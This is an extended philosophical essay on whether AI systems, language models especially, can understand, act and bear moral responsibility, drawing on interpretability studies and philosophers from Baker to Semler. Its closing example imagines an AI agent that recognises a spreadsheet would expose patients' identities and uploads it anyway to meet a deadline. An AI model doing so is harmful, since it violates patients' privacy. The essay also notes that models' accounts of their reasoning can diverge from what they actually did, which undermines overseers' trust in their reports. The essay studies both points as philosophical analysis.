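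Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those cases they explained only a small part of what the model was doing. The study shows that the model sometimes works in these ways, which is enough to refute the claim that it never does, but it doesn't show how often.

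### Models' accounts of their own workings

The same study traced how the model added a pair of two-digit numbers, and the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer. According to *how a llm thinks*, a blog post summarising the study, the model's explanation did not match the process they had observed.

A critic can argue from this finding that a machine's explanation of a decision might not describe how it made the decision. The model has learnt from a great deal of human writing, including many explanations of how to do sums, so it can produce a good explanation whether or not that explanation describes what happened inside it. Suppose the bank replaced its loan program with a language model, which told the nurse that her credit history was too short. That could be a good reason for refusing a loan and still have played no part in the refusal.

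But the result also counts against the critic, because the explanation can fail to match the process only if there is a process, and this one gets sums right. People, too, often can't say how they do what they do well. To turn left at speed, a cyclist first turns the handlebars slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean, but if asked, she will probably say that she turns them to the left. Being wrong about her method doesn't mean she can't ride. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because most adults learnt to add by following steps and can describe them fairly well. So the mismatch is good evidence that a model's explanations can be unreliable, but weak evidence that nothing intelligent produced the answer.

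A model asked about its inner states can repeat what people say about theirs. Lindsey avoided this problem in later experiments, which *Asymmetric Communication* summarises. He inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and measured whether this influenced what the model reported about its own state. Because he had chosen the concept, he could check the report against it. He found a limited, functional kind of introspective awareness that was highly unreliable and varied with the context. In other research on the same question, developers used extra training to give models a particular behavioural tendency, and the models could describe it when asked.

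In these experiments, a model's report about itself sometimes depends on the state it describes, so such reports are not always empty. This doesn't show that the model has experiences, since a car's fuel gauge also depends on the fuel level it shows. As *Asymmetric Communication* notes, Lindsey himself acknowledges that a model has a playbook for acting like an introspective agent whether or not it is one.

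*Asymmetric Communication* goes further and argues that no behavioural evidence could give a machine a place in the practice of asking for and giving reasons. A participant must be open to challenge and sanction by others and bear the consequences of losing their trust. On this account, having a place in the practice is a matter of position and not ability, so no test of an isolated system could detect it. If that is right, it gives little support to the objection as it stands, because the machine's problem would be its position among people, which greater intelligence would not change.

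### Failures and what "understanding" means

Language models also fail in ways that people who succeed at the same tasks usually don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found models weaker than people at abstraction and at applying their skills to new problems. In some studies, a model failed a task even though it had encoded the information needed to complete it.

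Failures like these bear on the gap premise because they cast doubt on what the successes show. A teacher can safely assume that a pupil who defines a triangle correctly can also pick one out, because children who can give the definition rarely fail to recognise a triangle. The same assumption about a machine is unjustified until someone has checked it. Even full marks on an exam written for people may therefore overstate what a model can do.

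A patchy ability is still an ability, so these failures don't show that the model understood nothing. Searle himself said that he understood French less well than English. The failures are also those of particular systems, which newer ones keep replacing, so a critic who relies on a list of failures has to keep revising it.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite versions of the same mistake. The first infers a mind with beliefs and feelings from fluent performance, while the second takes next-word prediction and the lack of a body as proof that models have no access to meaning. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. On this view, current models have a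 good deal of functional understanding within limited domains, but lack the bodies, continuous learning and stable inner state that human understanding would need.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't answer Searle's argument. Lin has shown that a program can have one sort of understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks. But this is close to acting intelligently, which Searle never denied a program could do. He was denying that programs have a different sort of understanding.

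Lin also points out that people are often vague about what they are assessing. GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who says that the language model doesn't understand genetics may be right about one component of a system that answers genetics questions quite well. This is the systems reply again, applied to a real system.

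Whether a model could learn meaning from text alone depends partly on what meaning is. Freire and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a clever octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people. It learns to predict what each will say and eventually impersonates one of them. It does well until a reply depends on circumstances it has never been able to observe. Bender and Koller take meaning to be the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argue that nobody could learn that relation from the words alone.

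Other theories of meaning make it more plausible that the octopus understands. According to distributional semantics, a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, and a language model has plenty of information about those. Some evidence also suggests that training on sequences can give a model information about the world behind them. In a study by Li and colleagues, which Freire and colleagues cite, a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed. An octopus that had worked out the state of the board from a list of moves would likewise be doing more than repeating noises.

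Freire and colleagues warn that researchers may find information in a model's internal states that the model does not robustly use. This is a fair concern about many studies, but it is less of a problem for the Othello result and the Texas swap, because in both cases the researchers changed the internal state and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. The warning is a stronger objection to the broader claim that these models understand language as people do.

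### Good moral answers and moral reasons

A machine, like a person, can give a good moral answer without reaching it for moral reasons. A shopkeeper may advise his son never to cheat a customer because cheating is unfair, or because he has noticed that cheats lose business.

Freire and colleagues define moral competence as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and to produce judgements that suit the context. They distinguish it from moral agency, which requires acting for moral reasons. They discuss a road-map by Haas and colleagues for evaluating moral competence in language models. The road-map starts from Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, which is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. If a friend gives wise advice for years, we explain her performance by her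 competence, but there is a serious alternative explanation when a language model performs as well.

A model that gives good moral answers may only be reproducing patterns from its training data, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. If you ask a model whether you may read your sister's diary, it can draw on many advice columns. One way to test for this is to change details that the columns never mention. A competent judge should change her answer if the sister is missing and the police need to know where she went, but not if the diary is green.

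Even this would not be conclusive, because moral judgements depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and a model could respond to the wrong one and still give the right answer. Haas and colleagues call this moral multidimensionality. They also point to pluralism, meaning that a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks and may have none of its own. Freire and colleagues regard pluralism as the most serious of the three problems. If a person defended either strict honesty or convenient lying depending on how you phrased the question, you would doubt that she held either view.

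The available results give some support to this doubt. Freire and colleagues cite studies in which models missed violations of human values, expressed different values when researchers reworded the prompt, and judged similar cases inconsistently. They also cite studies in which people rated models' moral answers more highly than human ones. Readers therefore judged the models' performance favorably, but the errors and inconsistencies suggest that the competence behind it is unreliable.

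Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could represent the moral outlooks of different cultures. He gave a 36-item moral questionnaire to models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, asking them to answer from the perspective of 19 cultural contexts, with 50 runs for each. For the smaller Mistral model, the assigned culture made no significant difference on 34 of the 36 items. Münker concludes that language models flatten moral diversity. But for the smaller Qwen model the culture made a significant difference on all but two items, so the conclusion doesn't hold equally for every model. (His measure of how far the models were from real respondents is hard to interpret. One average difference is 4.335, although answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4.)

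The study is also better evidence about impersonation than about moral competence. A thoughtful person from Lisbon might do badly if asked to fill in the questionnaire as a Nigerian or Japanese respondent, but still be an excellent judge of right and wrong.

How much a test could show depends on what "competence" includes. Freire and colleagues mention a strong sense that requires motivation and concern for others, and they say that current models lack it. No set of answers could establish this kind of competence, because a good enough mimic could give the same answers without caring about anyone. A weaker sense would require only that a model's answers reliably depend on moral considerations. Researchers could investigate that by varying the cases and tracing what happens inside the model, much as Lindsey and colleagues did in the Texas example.

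### Which readings the evidence bears on

The evidence is most useful if being intelligent means having the right inner process. It counts against the claim that a language model merely looks up its answers, and it lets researchers test more specific claims about process. It is only partly relevant to whether a model understands. Interventions can show that an internal state tracks Texas or the position of a game piece, but people who agree about that can still disagree about whether tracking amounts to meaning.

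None of these experiments settles whether models are conscious. Jefferson wanted a machine to feel the emotions it wrote about. Jones and Bergen found that asking witnesses about human experiences was among the least effective ways to tell the program from the person, perhaps because models have learnt from so much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. A machine's description of a feeling is therefore poor evidence that it has one. Freire and colleagues report that Patrick Butlin and colleagues drew up a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, such as whether a system has a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout it. Butlin's group concluded that current systems did not appear to be conscious but that future ones might meet some of the indicators. This conclusion depends on which theories are right, and theories disagree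 about whether consciousness depends on how a system is organised or on its being alive.

Most experts surveyed agree with Butlin and colleagues about current AI systems. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, cited by Freire and colleagues, about 82 per cent rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems were conscious, and about 3 per cent accepted it or leaned towards it. In a more recent survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 1 per cent for the likelihood that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024. Their median estimates were 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100. These are informed guesses, and the philosophers gave theirs before the chatbots in these studies existed.

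If being intelligent means being intelligent in the way humans are, the gap premise is probably true of current language models. They learn from far more text than anyone could read, they have no bodies, and their weaknesses differ from ours. Some of them have seemed more human than actual people did, but a model can seem human without being much like us, just as an actor can play a surgeon convincingly without being much like one.

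All this evidence is about language models, and the bank's program may not be one. If the program only adds up points for income and postcode, the finding that Claude represents Texas internally doesn't help the nurse's brother understand it. He would learn more by asking the bank how the points work.

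## Why critics say a machine without a mind cannot be responsible

Philosophers who deny that machines can be morally responsible usually argue that machines lack something other than intelligence, such as a point of view, intentions, freedom or feelings. Some allow that a machine might be extremely intelligent, but say that this wouldn't make it responsible. Their arguments therefore support the responsibility premise only if "being intelligent" means having one of these other things.

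### Whether machines act at all

The gap premise grants that machines act intelligently. Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, rejected even this, if acting means more than producing behaviour. A falling tree does something to the car beneath it, but it doesn't perform an action. Baker argued that computers don't perform actions either:

- An agent must be able to form intentions.
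- Nothing can form intentions without a first-person perspective.
- Machines have no first-person perspective.
- So machines are not agents.

If she is right, a computer can't lie, make a promise or have wicked intentions, and blaming one makes no sense.

Baker holds that agents have intentions by definition. Some philosophers use a weaker definition, on which even bacteria are agents. But nobody blames bacteria for what they do, so meeting the weaker definition does little to show that a machine can be blamed.

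Her argument for the first-person perspective is more interesting. In one of her examples, a millionaire loses his memory and ends up working on a farm. He reads about a missing millionaire without realising that he is that man. Then he wins the lottery, and reads that the missing man's fortune has collapsed. He now believes that he is rich and that the missing millionaire is poor, although they are the same person. So thinking about yourself as yourself is different from thinking about someone who happens to be you. Intentions seem to need the first kind of thought. If he decided that the missing millionaire ought to phone his family, he wouldn't make the call, because he doesn't know that he is the millionaire.

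Jen Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), cites an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that action doesn't need thoughts of this kind. Even if Baker is right that it does, she still has to show that machines can't have such thoughts.

Baker gives two reasons. One is that nobody can get from facts about a person to the thought "that person is me" just by following a set of rules. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was the killer. So, Baker argues, nobody could program a computer to have a first-person perspective. But people presumably don't acquire a first-person perspective by following such rules either. If they acquire it in some other way, a machine might too.

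Baker's other reason is that a computer uses "I" only as a name for itself. A woman who says "I have heartburn" may be wrong about the heartburn, but she can't be wrong about whose it is. Baker imagines a computer that answers correctly when it refers to itself by name, but answers as if it were a different computer whenever it has to say "I". The example shows that a computer could misuse the word, but it doesn't show that every computer must lack a point of view. Small children sometimes say "you" when they mean themselves, and we don't conclude that they lack a point of view.

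Some machines also need something like the distinction in Baker's story. Suppose a delivery robot receives a message that robot 12 has a flat battery. It will go to the charger only if it registers that it is robot 12. Baker could say this isn't a real first-person thought, but she would then have to explain what a real one adds. She can't simply say it adds consciousness, because she agrees for the sake of argument to count any internal state with the right content as a thought.

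Her argument depends on self-consciousness, meaning the ability to think of oneself as oneself. She wrote that machines would lack it however "intelligent" they were.

### Intentions and freedom

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, allowed computers much more than Baker did. Drawing on standard accounts of action, she listed five conditions that behaviour must meet before anyone can judge it morally:

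1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The agent's internal state causes this outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world outside the agent.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks that computers easily meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. The loan program produces a letter, processes inside the computer cause it to do so, and the letter reaches the nurse and harms her. But Johnson denies that these processes are mental states. She thinks that calling them mental only stretches the word.

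Johnson adds that even if a computer had mental states, it would not have an intending to act that came from its own freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Both think a woman called Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both can see a gun. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. Johnson says the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious but thinks morality would make no sense without it.

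The story may not support as much as she wants. If nothing about John explains why he shot and Jack didn't, John's becoming a killer begins to look like bad luck. Most people would look for some further difference, such as John's temper or how little he cared about Mary's life. Compatibilists, who think people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, would say John was free if he acted from his own reasons and character. That kind of freedom is less mysterious, and it's much less obvious that machines couldn't have it.

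Some of Johnson's opponents accept that freedom requires indeterminism, but point out that some computers are not deterministic. She replies that we have no way of knowing whether their indeterminism is like ours in the way that matters morally. This is a fair reply to someone who claims that such a computer is free. But it doesn't support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents on their own, because if we can't tell whether their indeterminism is like ours, we can't rule out that it is.

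Another of Johnson's reasons is that computers always operate together with the people who design and use them. She describes a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She thinks the same is true of a program that learns to break into other computers, because it learns the way someone programmed it to. If the designer and the user can't foresee what it will do, they are taking a risk with other people's safety. She therefore calls computers "moral entities", which are part of the moral world but not agents by themselves.

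This explains well why the bank can't escape blame by pointing to its program. It is a weaker reason to think that no program could ever share the blame, since parents and teachers influence what a child becomes, and the child can still grow up to be responsible.

Johnson's case depends on intention and freedom. Making the loan program cleverer would not affect it at all.

### Whether knowing right from wrong takes consciousness

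Kenneth Einar Himma argued in 2009 that moral agency requires consciousness. He starts from free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, which philosophers generally think are each necessary for moral agency and together sufficient for it. Someone injected with a drug that makes them uncontrollably angry, for example, doesn't freely choose what they do next. For Himma, knowledge of right and wrong includes understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasping basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it. It also includes noticing which facts make a principle relevant and applying the principle correctly in clear cases.

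Himma thinks that consciousness underlies these abilities, though they sound a lot like intelligence. He separately argues that praise and punishment are rational only as responses to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. On this view, the brother's anger at the loan program is irrational because the program can't feel ashamed, and better calculations would not change that.

Semler has defended the opposite view in the thesis and again in a journal article. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being without any experiences could have each of the capacities that moral agency seems to require.

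Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but these don't have to feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, though she probably isn't thinking about it and the belief doesn't feel like anything. A critic could object that she is still a conscious person, and that a being with no experiences at all might have no beliefs. Semler answers that none of the most popular theories of belief mentions experience. Depending on the theory, a belief is a representation, a state with a certain causal role, or a pattern in how someone behaves.

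Moral concepts are a harder case, because one of them is the concept of pain. Semler argues that we think about other people's pain without feeling it. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what they do. Similarly, someone who has never lost a friend can have the concept of grief, and a blind person can have the concept of red. These comparisons support the argument but don't quite settle it, because someone who has never grieved has probably been sad, and a blind person has other sensations. Neither example shows what a being with no experiences at all could understand.

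Semler's reply to the argument about blame is that deserving praise is different from being able to enjoy it. If the purpose of praising someone is to make her happy, there is no point in praising a being that can't be happy, but it might still have done something praiseworthy. People often blame tyrants who died centuries ago and can't feel ashamed of anything. (Himma could reply that the tyrants were able to feel shame when they committed their crimes.)

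In the thesis, Semler concedes that if responsibility is explained in terms of attitudes such as resentment and guilt, being responsible might require the ability to feel them, although some philosophers think that even these attitudes don't require consciousness. Punishment that aims to make wrongdoers suffer also seems to require someone who can suffer. So a being without consciousness might be a moral agent but not a fitting target of the kind of anger that the nurse's brother feels.

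### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a being that feels nothing could not be a moral agent. Her example is the zombie from the philosophy of mind, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. It might give money to charity or betray its friends, but it would never feel sympathy or guilt. In her view, algorithms resemble zombies, although they match us only at certain tasks.

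She holds that zombies and algorithms lack sentience, which she defines as the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. She argues that a moral agent has to respond to moral reasons, that a consideration is a reason for you only if it matters to you, and that nothing matters to a being that can't feel.

Suppose a robot offers to carry your heavy shopping. Véliz says that your aching arms are not a reason for the robot. It is following an instruction, with no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like. She has similar doubts about a zombie that steps off your foot when you tell it that it's hurting you. If it has never felt pain, it may not be responding to the reason you gave.

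Véliz accepts that people can sympathise with a pain they haven't felt themselves. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what other pains are like. Véliz also follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. Without some feeling or passion, a being could believe that cruelty is wrong and do nothing about it.

Semler objects that this treats what is usual as necessary. People generally do feel the force of moral reasons, but they also make moral decisions without much feeling, and their feelings sometimes mislead them. If we found out that feelings had played no part in a person's sensible and flexible moral decisions, we wouldn't say that she had failed to respond to reasons.

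The point about Hume also has a good answer. Belief may need help from desire, but on an account that many philosophers now take from Hume, a desire is whatever works with a belief to produce action, and it need not feel like anything. On that account, a machine that desired to do what is right and believed that helping a stranger is right could help the stranger for a moral reason.

Pain is still a problem for Semler's view. If pain is bad because of how it feels, a zombie knows that pain is bad without knowing what makes it bad. Semler replies that moral understanding is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in her own words, and work out what to say about similar cases. A zombie could do all of this, because by definition it behaves just as we do. Semler also argues in the thesis that people can grasp the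 moral importance of being a refugee without having been one. But Véliz could agree, since she requires only some experience of pleasure and pain.

So they disagree about whether understanding why pain matters is more than being able to reason well about it, much as Searle and his critics disagree about understanding Chinese. Semler's position is more convincing for wrongs that aren't mainly a matter of causing bad feelings. Judging the nurse by her neighbourhood is unfair even if she never finds out or feels hurt, and a being that had never felt anything might be able to see why.

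Véliz rejects the idea that algorithms fail to be moral agents only because they aren't yet clever enough, partly because almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might not care about anyone. She also thinks psychopaths show that intelligence is not enough. Some are highly intelligent, but they feel no guilt or sympathy, and she says they can't appreciate morality.

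This is a reasonable argument against the view that intelligence guarantees moral agency. It gives much less support to the claim that moral agency requires sentience, because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain. At most it suggests that moral agents need moral emotions. Semler points out that psychopaths might be moral agents who behave badly, and notes in the thesis that studies of their moral reasoning are few and often conflict.

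Véliz has two further arguments that would apply even to a machine that behaved very well. She doubts that anyone could reduce morality to instructions, since a program told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child. She also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame for carelessness. As Semler says of a similar argument, the difficulty about instructions concerns how engineers program machines, not whether machines are conscious. The worry about carelessness is a good reason to keep holding people responsible, but the bad effects of treating algorithms as moral agents would not show that they aren't moral agents.

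### Why random choice is not enough

The most recent of these critics, Joseph Keshet (2026), writes about language models in particular. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, he argues that only a being that can commit itself to what it does can be responsible. Someone who lies deliberately has committed herself to deceiving another person, but someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure hasn't committed himself to anything, and we don't blame him. Keshet thinks that commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own, and that this sort of agency is also the free will that responsibility requires. He argues that language models lack both the intentionality and the ability, so they can't be responsible.

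Keshet compares a language model to a thermometer. If a thermometer reads 22 degrees in a freezing room, it is faulty but not mistaken, because its intentionality is only derived. He thinks the same is true of a language model's words, since the model has learnt how words relate to one another but not how they relate to the world. He extends this argument to models that also process images or sound, because studies suggest that they often rely on patterns in text instead of what is in the picture. This argument is weaker than the one about text alone, since a future model might make much better use of pictures.

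The title of Keshet's paper refers to how these models produce their answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a procedure selects one. The procedure may always take the most probable token, or it may pick at random from among the likelier ones, which is a form of sampling. With sampling, the same question can get different answers, which may look as if the model is choosing between them. Keshet replies that randomness makes an answer unpredictable but doesn't make it the model's own. He says much the same about models that produce several lines of reasoning and select the most common conclusion, which in his view are not weighing one reason against another.

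He is right that randomness isn't choice, so sampling can't turn a model into an agent. But it doesn't follow that a model that uses sampling can't be one. A man who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants is still an agent. Developers can also switch sampling off, and nobody would think that this settled whether the model was responsible for its answers.

If a model weighs reasons, it must do so before sampling, in the processing that makes some tokens more probable than others. In the Anthropic study, Claude planned rhymes during this processing. Planning a rhyme is far from making a moral commitment, but it shows that a good deal can happen at this stage.

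Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn by predicting the next token in human writing, and that sampling is not part of their training. But developers now also train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This might not give a model any commitments, but a critic who argues from how models learn needs to account for it.

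Keshet replies to several objections, including one from functionalists, who think a state is a belief or an intention because of its causal role, not because of what it's made of. He answers that a model could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. Block's table of conversations is an example. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, so they can agree with Keshet about the table. He also says that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic meaning and ownership. Functionalists think the right organisation would provide both, so he needs an independent argument against them, and he relies largely on Searle for it.

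Dennett's followers say that a system is an agent if it is useful to treat it as having beliefs and desires. Keshet answers that even if attributing beliefs to a system helps us predict its behaviour, this doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. Here too, he assumes a distinction between real and merely useful attributions that his opponents reject.

Keshet's reply to compatibilists is more modest. He agrees that freedom doesn't require indeterminism, so he avoids Johnson's difficulty about knowing which kind a computer has. But he says that language models fail the compatibilist test too, because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what they do. Yet a model governed by statistical correlations could also respond to reasons, just as we can although chemical reactions govern what our brains do. Keshet may still be right about the models, since they have judged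 similar moral cases inconsistently, but the evidence comes from tests of that kind, not from the fact that the models are statistical.

His best example concerns promises. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. A person who makes a promise is still bound by it the next day, and usually knows it, but many chatbots have no access to what they wrote the day before. Developers can give them a record of it, but a chatbot can have a record of a promise without being committed to it.

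Of these critics, Keshet comes closest to equating being intelligent with understanding what words mean. But he also requires ownership and freedom, so a model that understood every word it produced might still fail his test. He leaves open whether intrinsic intentionality could have a purely physical basis, and he argues only about models that work by predicting and sampling tokens, so his argument does not rule out that a different kind of machine could be responsible.

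### Doing wrong without deserving blame

Semler agrees with the critics about current machines. The thesis argues that current language models can't act intentionally because they lack mental states, and that they have very little of the moral competence that moral agency requires. But a later machine could in principle overcome both shortcomings without being conscious.

Semler also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent that people often treat as one. A "deontic" moral agent is one whose actions can be morally right or wrong. This requires intentional action and some moral concepts, such as wrongness. A "responsible" moral agent can also deserve praise or blame, which requires the ability to respond to moral reasons and an understanding of how those reasons bear on what to do.

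A child who punches a classmate has done something wrong, but she may not be fully responsible for it. Similarly, Lennie in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men* is a man with a serious cognitive impairment who kills animals and eventually a person. He has some sense that he has done wrong, but he lacks the understanding that would make him responsible.

Someone might object that we call the girl's punch wrong only to teach her. Semler answers that we say the same about children we will never meet and adults whom teaching could not help. The girl may also be a slightly responsible agent rather than a different type of agent. Semler replies that although responsibility comes in degrees, an action is either open to moral judgement or not.

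A machine might therefore do wrong without deserving blame. A future loan program might have beliefs and intentions and know that unfairness is wrong, but have a poor grasp of why it is unfair to judge people by where they live. If it turned the nurse down, it would wrong her, but her brother would be mistaken to blame it. The bank might deserve blame for letting such a program decide, just as it would for leaving the decision to a child. Semler thinks that nobody might be responsible for the program's own wrong, however, and that a genuine responsibility gap can arise in this way.

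Semler gives intelligence a larger part in responsibility than most of the critics do, requiring a responsible agent to be able to apply moral concepts to new cases and explain its decisions. A being could have these abilities without thinking as humans do. These requirements may even be too demanding. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn him in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to the features that make his action right, even though he can't see that it is right. Many readers will think Huck deserves a great deal of praise. Semler accepts Arpaly's account but denies that he deserves any, because his moral understanding is too undeveloped.

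## Whether intelligence is what makes an agent responsible

Both supporters and opponents of machine responsibility have often assumed that a computer with the right kind of intelligence would be responsible for what it did. Johnson and Powers observe in *Computers as Surrogate Agents* that discussions of this possibility generally turn into debates about the nature of intelligence and agency. But critics such as Véliz and Himma think responsibility depends on feeling or consciousness, so their views do little to support the responsibility premise, which needs an argument connecting responsibility with intelligence itself.

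### Skill and answering for what one does

The best such argument comes from Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. They agree with Ryle that being intelligent is nothing more than having a rich set of dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain conditions. For example, a vase is fragile if it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. A dog may have a strong disposition to sit when its master tells it to, but that disposition isn't robust if the dog ignores the same command from everyone else.

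Kasirzadeh and McGeer use the term "agent-centered abilities" for abilities that have to be acquired and kept up through practice. A dog's ability to sit on command is one, but a vase's fragility is not, because it takes no practice. Like Ryle, they keep the word "intelligent" for abilities that are skills and not just habits. They then have to explain how a good driver can cope with an endless variety of roads and weather. Her brain can't already contain a response to each, or it would be something like Block's table of conversations. They answer that she keeps adjusting her skill as she uses it.

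To correct her driving, a driver has to notice what went wrong and treat it as a reason to drive differently. She can then take advice, explain why she braked, and work out what to do on a road she has never seen. So she is responsible for her driving in one straightforward sense, because she regulates it herself.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer then ask which machines could have abilities of this kind. In older, rule-based AI, programmers wrote the rules and the program applied them. An opponent who finds a way to beat a rule-based chess program can beat it the same way every time, because losing doesn't change the program. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think its ability to play is more like the fragility of glass than a skill. A reinforcement-learning system is different, because the rewards and penalties it receives change how it plays. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players of the board game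 Go in 2016, learnt partly in this way.

One reason given for denying that the rule-based program has abilities is that it doesn't initiate its own programming. That would also deny abilities to a reinforcement-learning system, since engineers decide when it trains and what earns it a reward. But children don't choose their lessons either, and they still acquire skills. The better reason is that practice changes the reinforcement-learning system but not the rule-based program.

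Even so, Kasirzadeh and McGeer call the abilities of reinforcement-learning systems "blended", because they don't fit neatly under habit or skill. A pianist must practise to stay good, whereas a trained system keeps its ability without practice, and engineers can copy that ability whole into another machine. The system never gets tired or nervous, but it may fail after a small change that wouldn't trouble a person, and it's hard to predict which changes will make it fail. A driver can quickly get used to an unfamiliar car or to driving on the left, while even advanced systems often need more training before they can use an ability elsewhere. These differences may be connected, since a brain that has to keep rebuilding a skill can rebuild it to suit new conditions.

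Kasirzadeh and McGeer caution that a program that gets better at a game may only be collecting more reward, without grasping why one strategy beats another. But they find it plausible that the difference between the two is one of degree, and that a machine sensitive enough to its circumstances would have to represent reasons and not merely react to them. They hold that if future systems can do that, those systems will be responsible agents in the same basic sense as the driver. They leave open whether such systems would be *morally* responsible, which would take sensitivity to moral reasons. They don't know whether corrective feedback could produce that sensitivity or whether it depends on human feelings.

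A safe-breaker can improve after every failure and explain every choice, but this doesn't show that she understands why theft is wrong. So the argument shows at most that human-like skill is enough for a basic sort of responsibility. The responsibility premise, however, says that human-like intelligence is necessary for moral responsibility. The paper's explanation of why skill matters helps the premise, because it says that skilled people treat facts as reasons. But if that is why skill matters, an agent that responded to reasons without skills like ours should qualify as responsible too.

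### Recognising reasons and acting on them

In their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out what responding to reasons involves. They wanted an account of control that compatibilists could accept. According to *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness*, they called this kind of control "guidance control" and held that it requires two factors, one of which is ownership of the mechanism that produces the action.

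Suppose a learner turns right in a car with two steering wheels. Her instructor would have forced the car right if she had tried to go left, but he didn't need to touch his wheel. She guided the car even though she couldn't have made it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the mechanism that actually led to the action, here the learner's ordinary thinking, and ask how it would have responded if there had been good reason to act differently.

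They divide this into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Receptivity has to be regular. Someone who recognises that £1,000 is too much for a ticket, but not that £2,000 is, isn't keeping track of reasons to save money. The agent must also recognise some moral reasons. The requirement for reactivity is much weaker, because people often see what they ought to do and fail to do it. The same mechanism only has to lead the agent, in some possible situation, to act differently because there is sufficient reason to.

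This is stricter than an earlier version of the theory. Whiteley (1992) criticised Fischer and Ravizza's claim that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a "weakly reasons-responsive" mechanism. Such a mechanism only has to respond to at least one sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. A robber who would stop only if he saw a yellow umbrella, because he takes yellow umbrellas to be a sufficient reason not to rob people, would pass that test. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, nevertheless holds that weak responsiveness is sufficient for both people and machines. It adds that responsiveness doesn't require superior intelligence and that current language models arguably show some. The claim about language models is easier to accept than the claim that weak responsiveness is sufficient, since Fischer and Ravizza came to think it was too weak.

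#### An AI agent and a spreadsheet

A clinic's manager might ask an AI agent, a program that uses software to carry out tasks by itself, to publish last year's waiting times on the clinic's website by five o'clock. The quickest way is to upload a spreadsheet that also contains patients' names and diagnoses. Whether or not the agent uploads it, we can't learn much about what it responds to from that one outcome, so we need to know what it would do if the facts were different.

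| What changes | What an agent that responded to patients' privacy would do |
|---|---|
| Someone invented all the patients to test the website | Upload the file |
| The names are gone, but birth dates and postcodes still identify people | Hold the file back |
| Every patient has freely agreed to publication | Upload the file |
| The manager mentions that nobody will check | Hold the file back |
| The clinic could no longer be fined for a leak | Hold the file back |

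An agent that blocks any file containing the word "diagnosis" does the right thing in the original case. But because it responds only to the word, it also blocks the file of invented patients, and it would publish a file that listed everyone's illnesses under another heading. Another agent that holds the file back only when the clinic might be fined may be responding to a reason, but that reason is the clinic's money, not the patients' privacy.

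A more worrying agent correctly records in its working notes that the file would expose real people, that postcodes would identify them and that a lack of checks makes no difference, then uploads the file to meet the deadline. The notes alone don't prove that it recognised any of this, since a model's account of its reasoning can differ from what happened inside it. But if researchers traced the process and found that the agent did distinguish the cases, it would be receptive, at least to facts about privacy.

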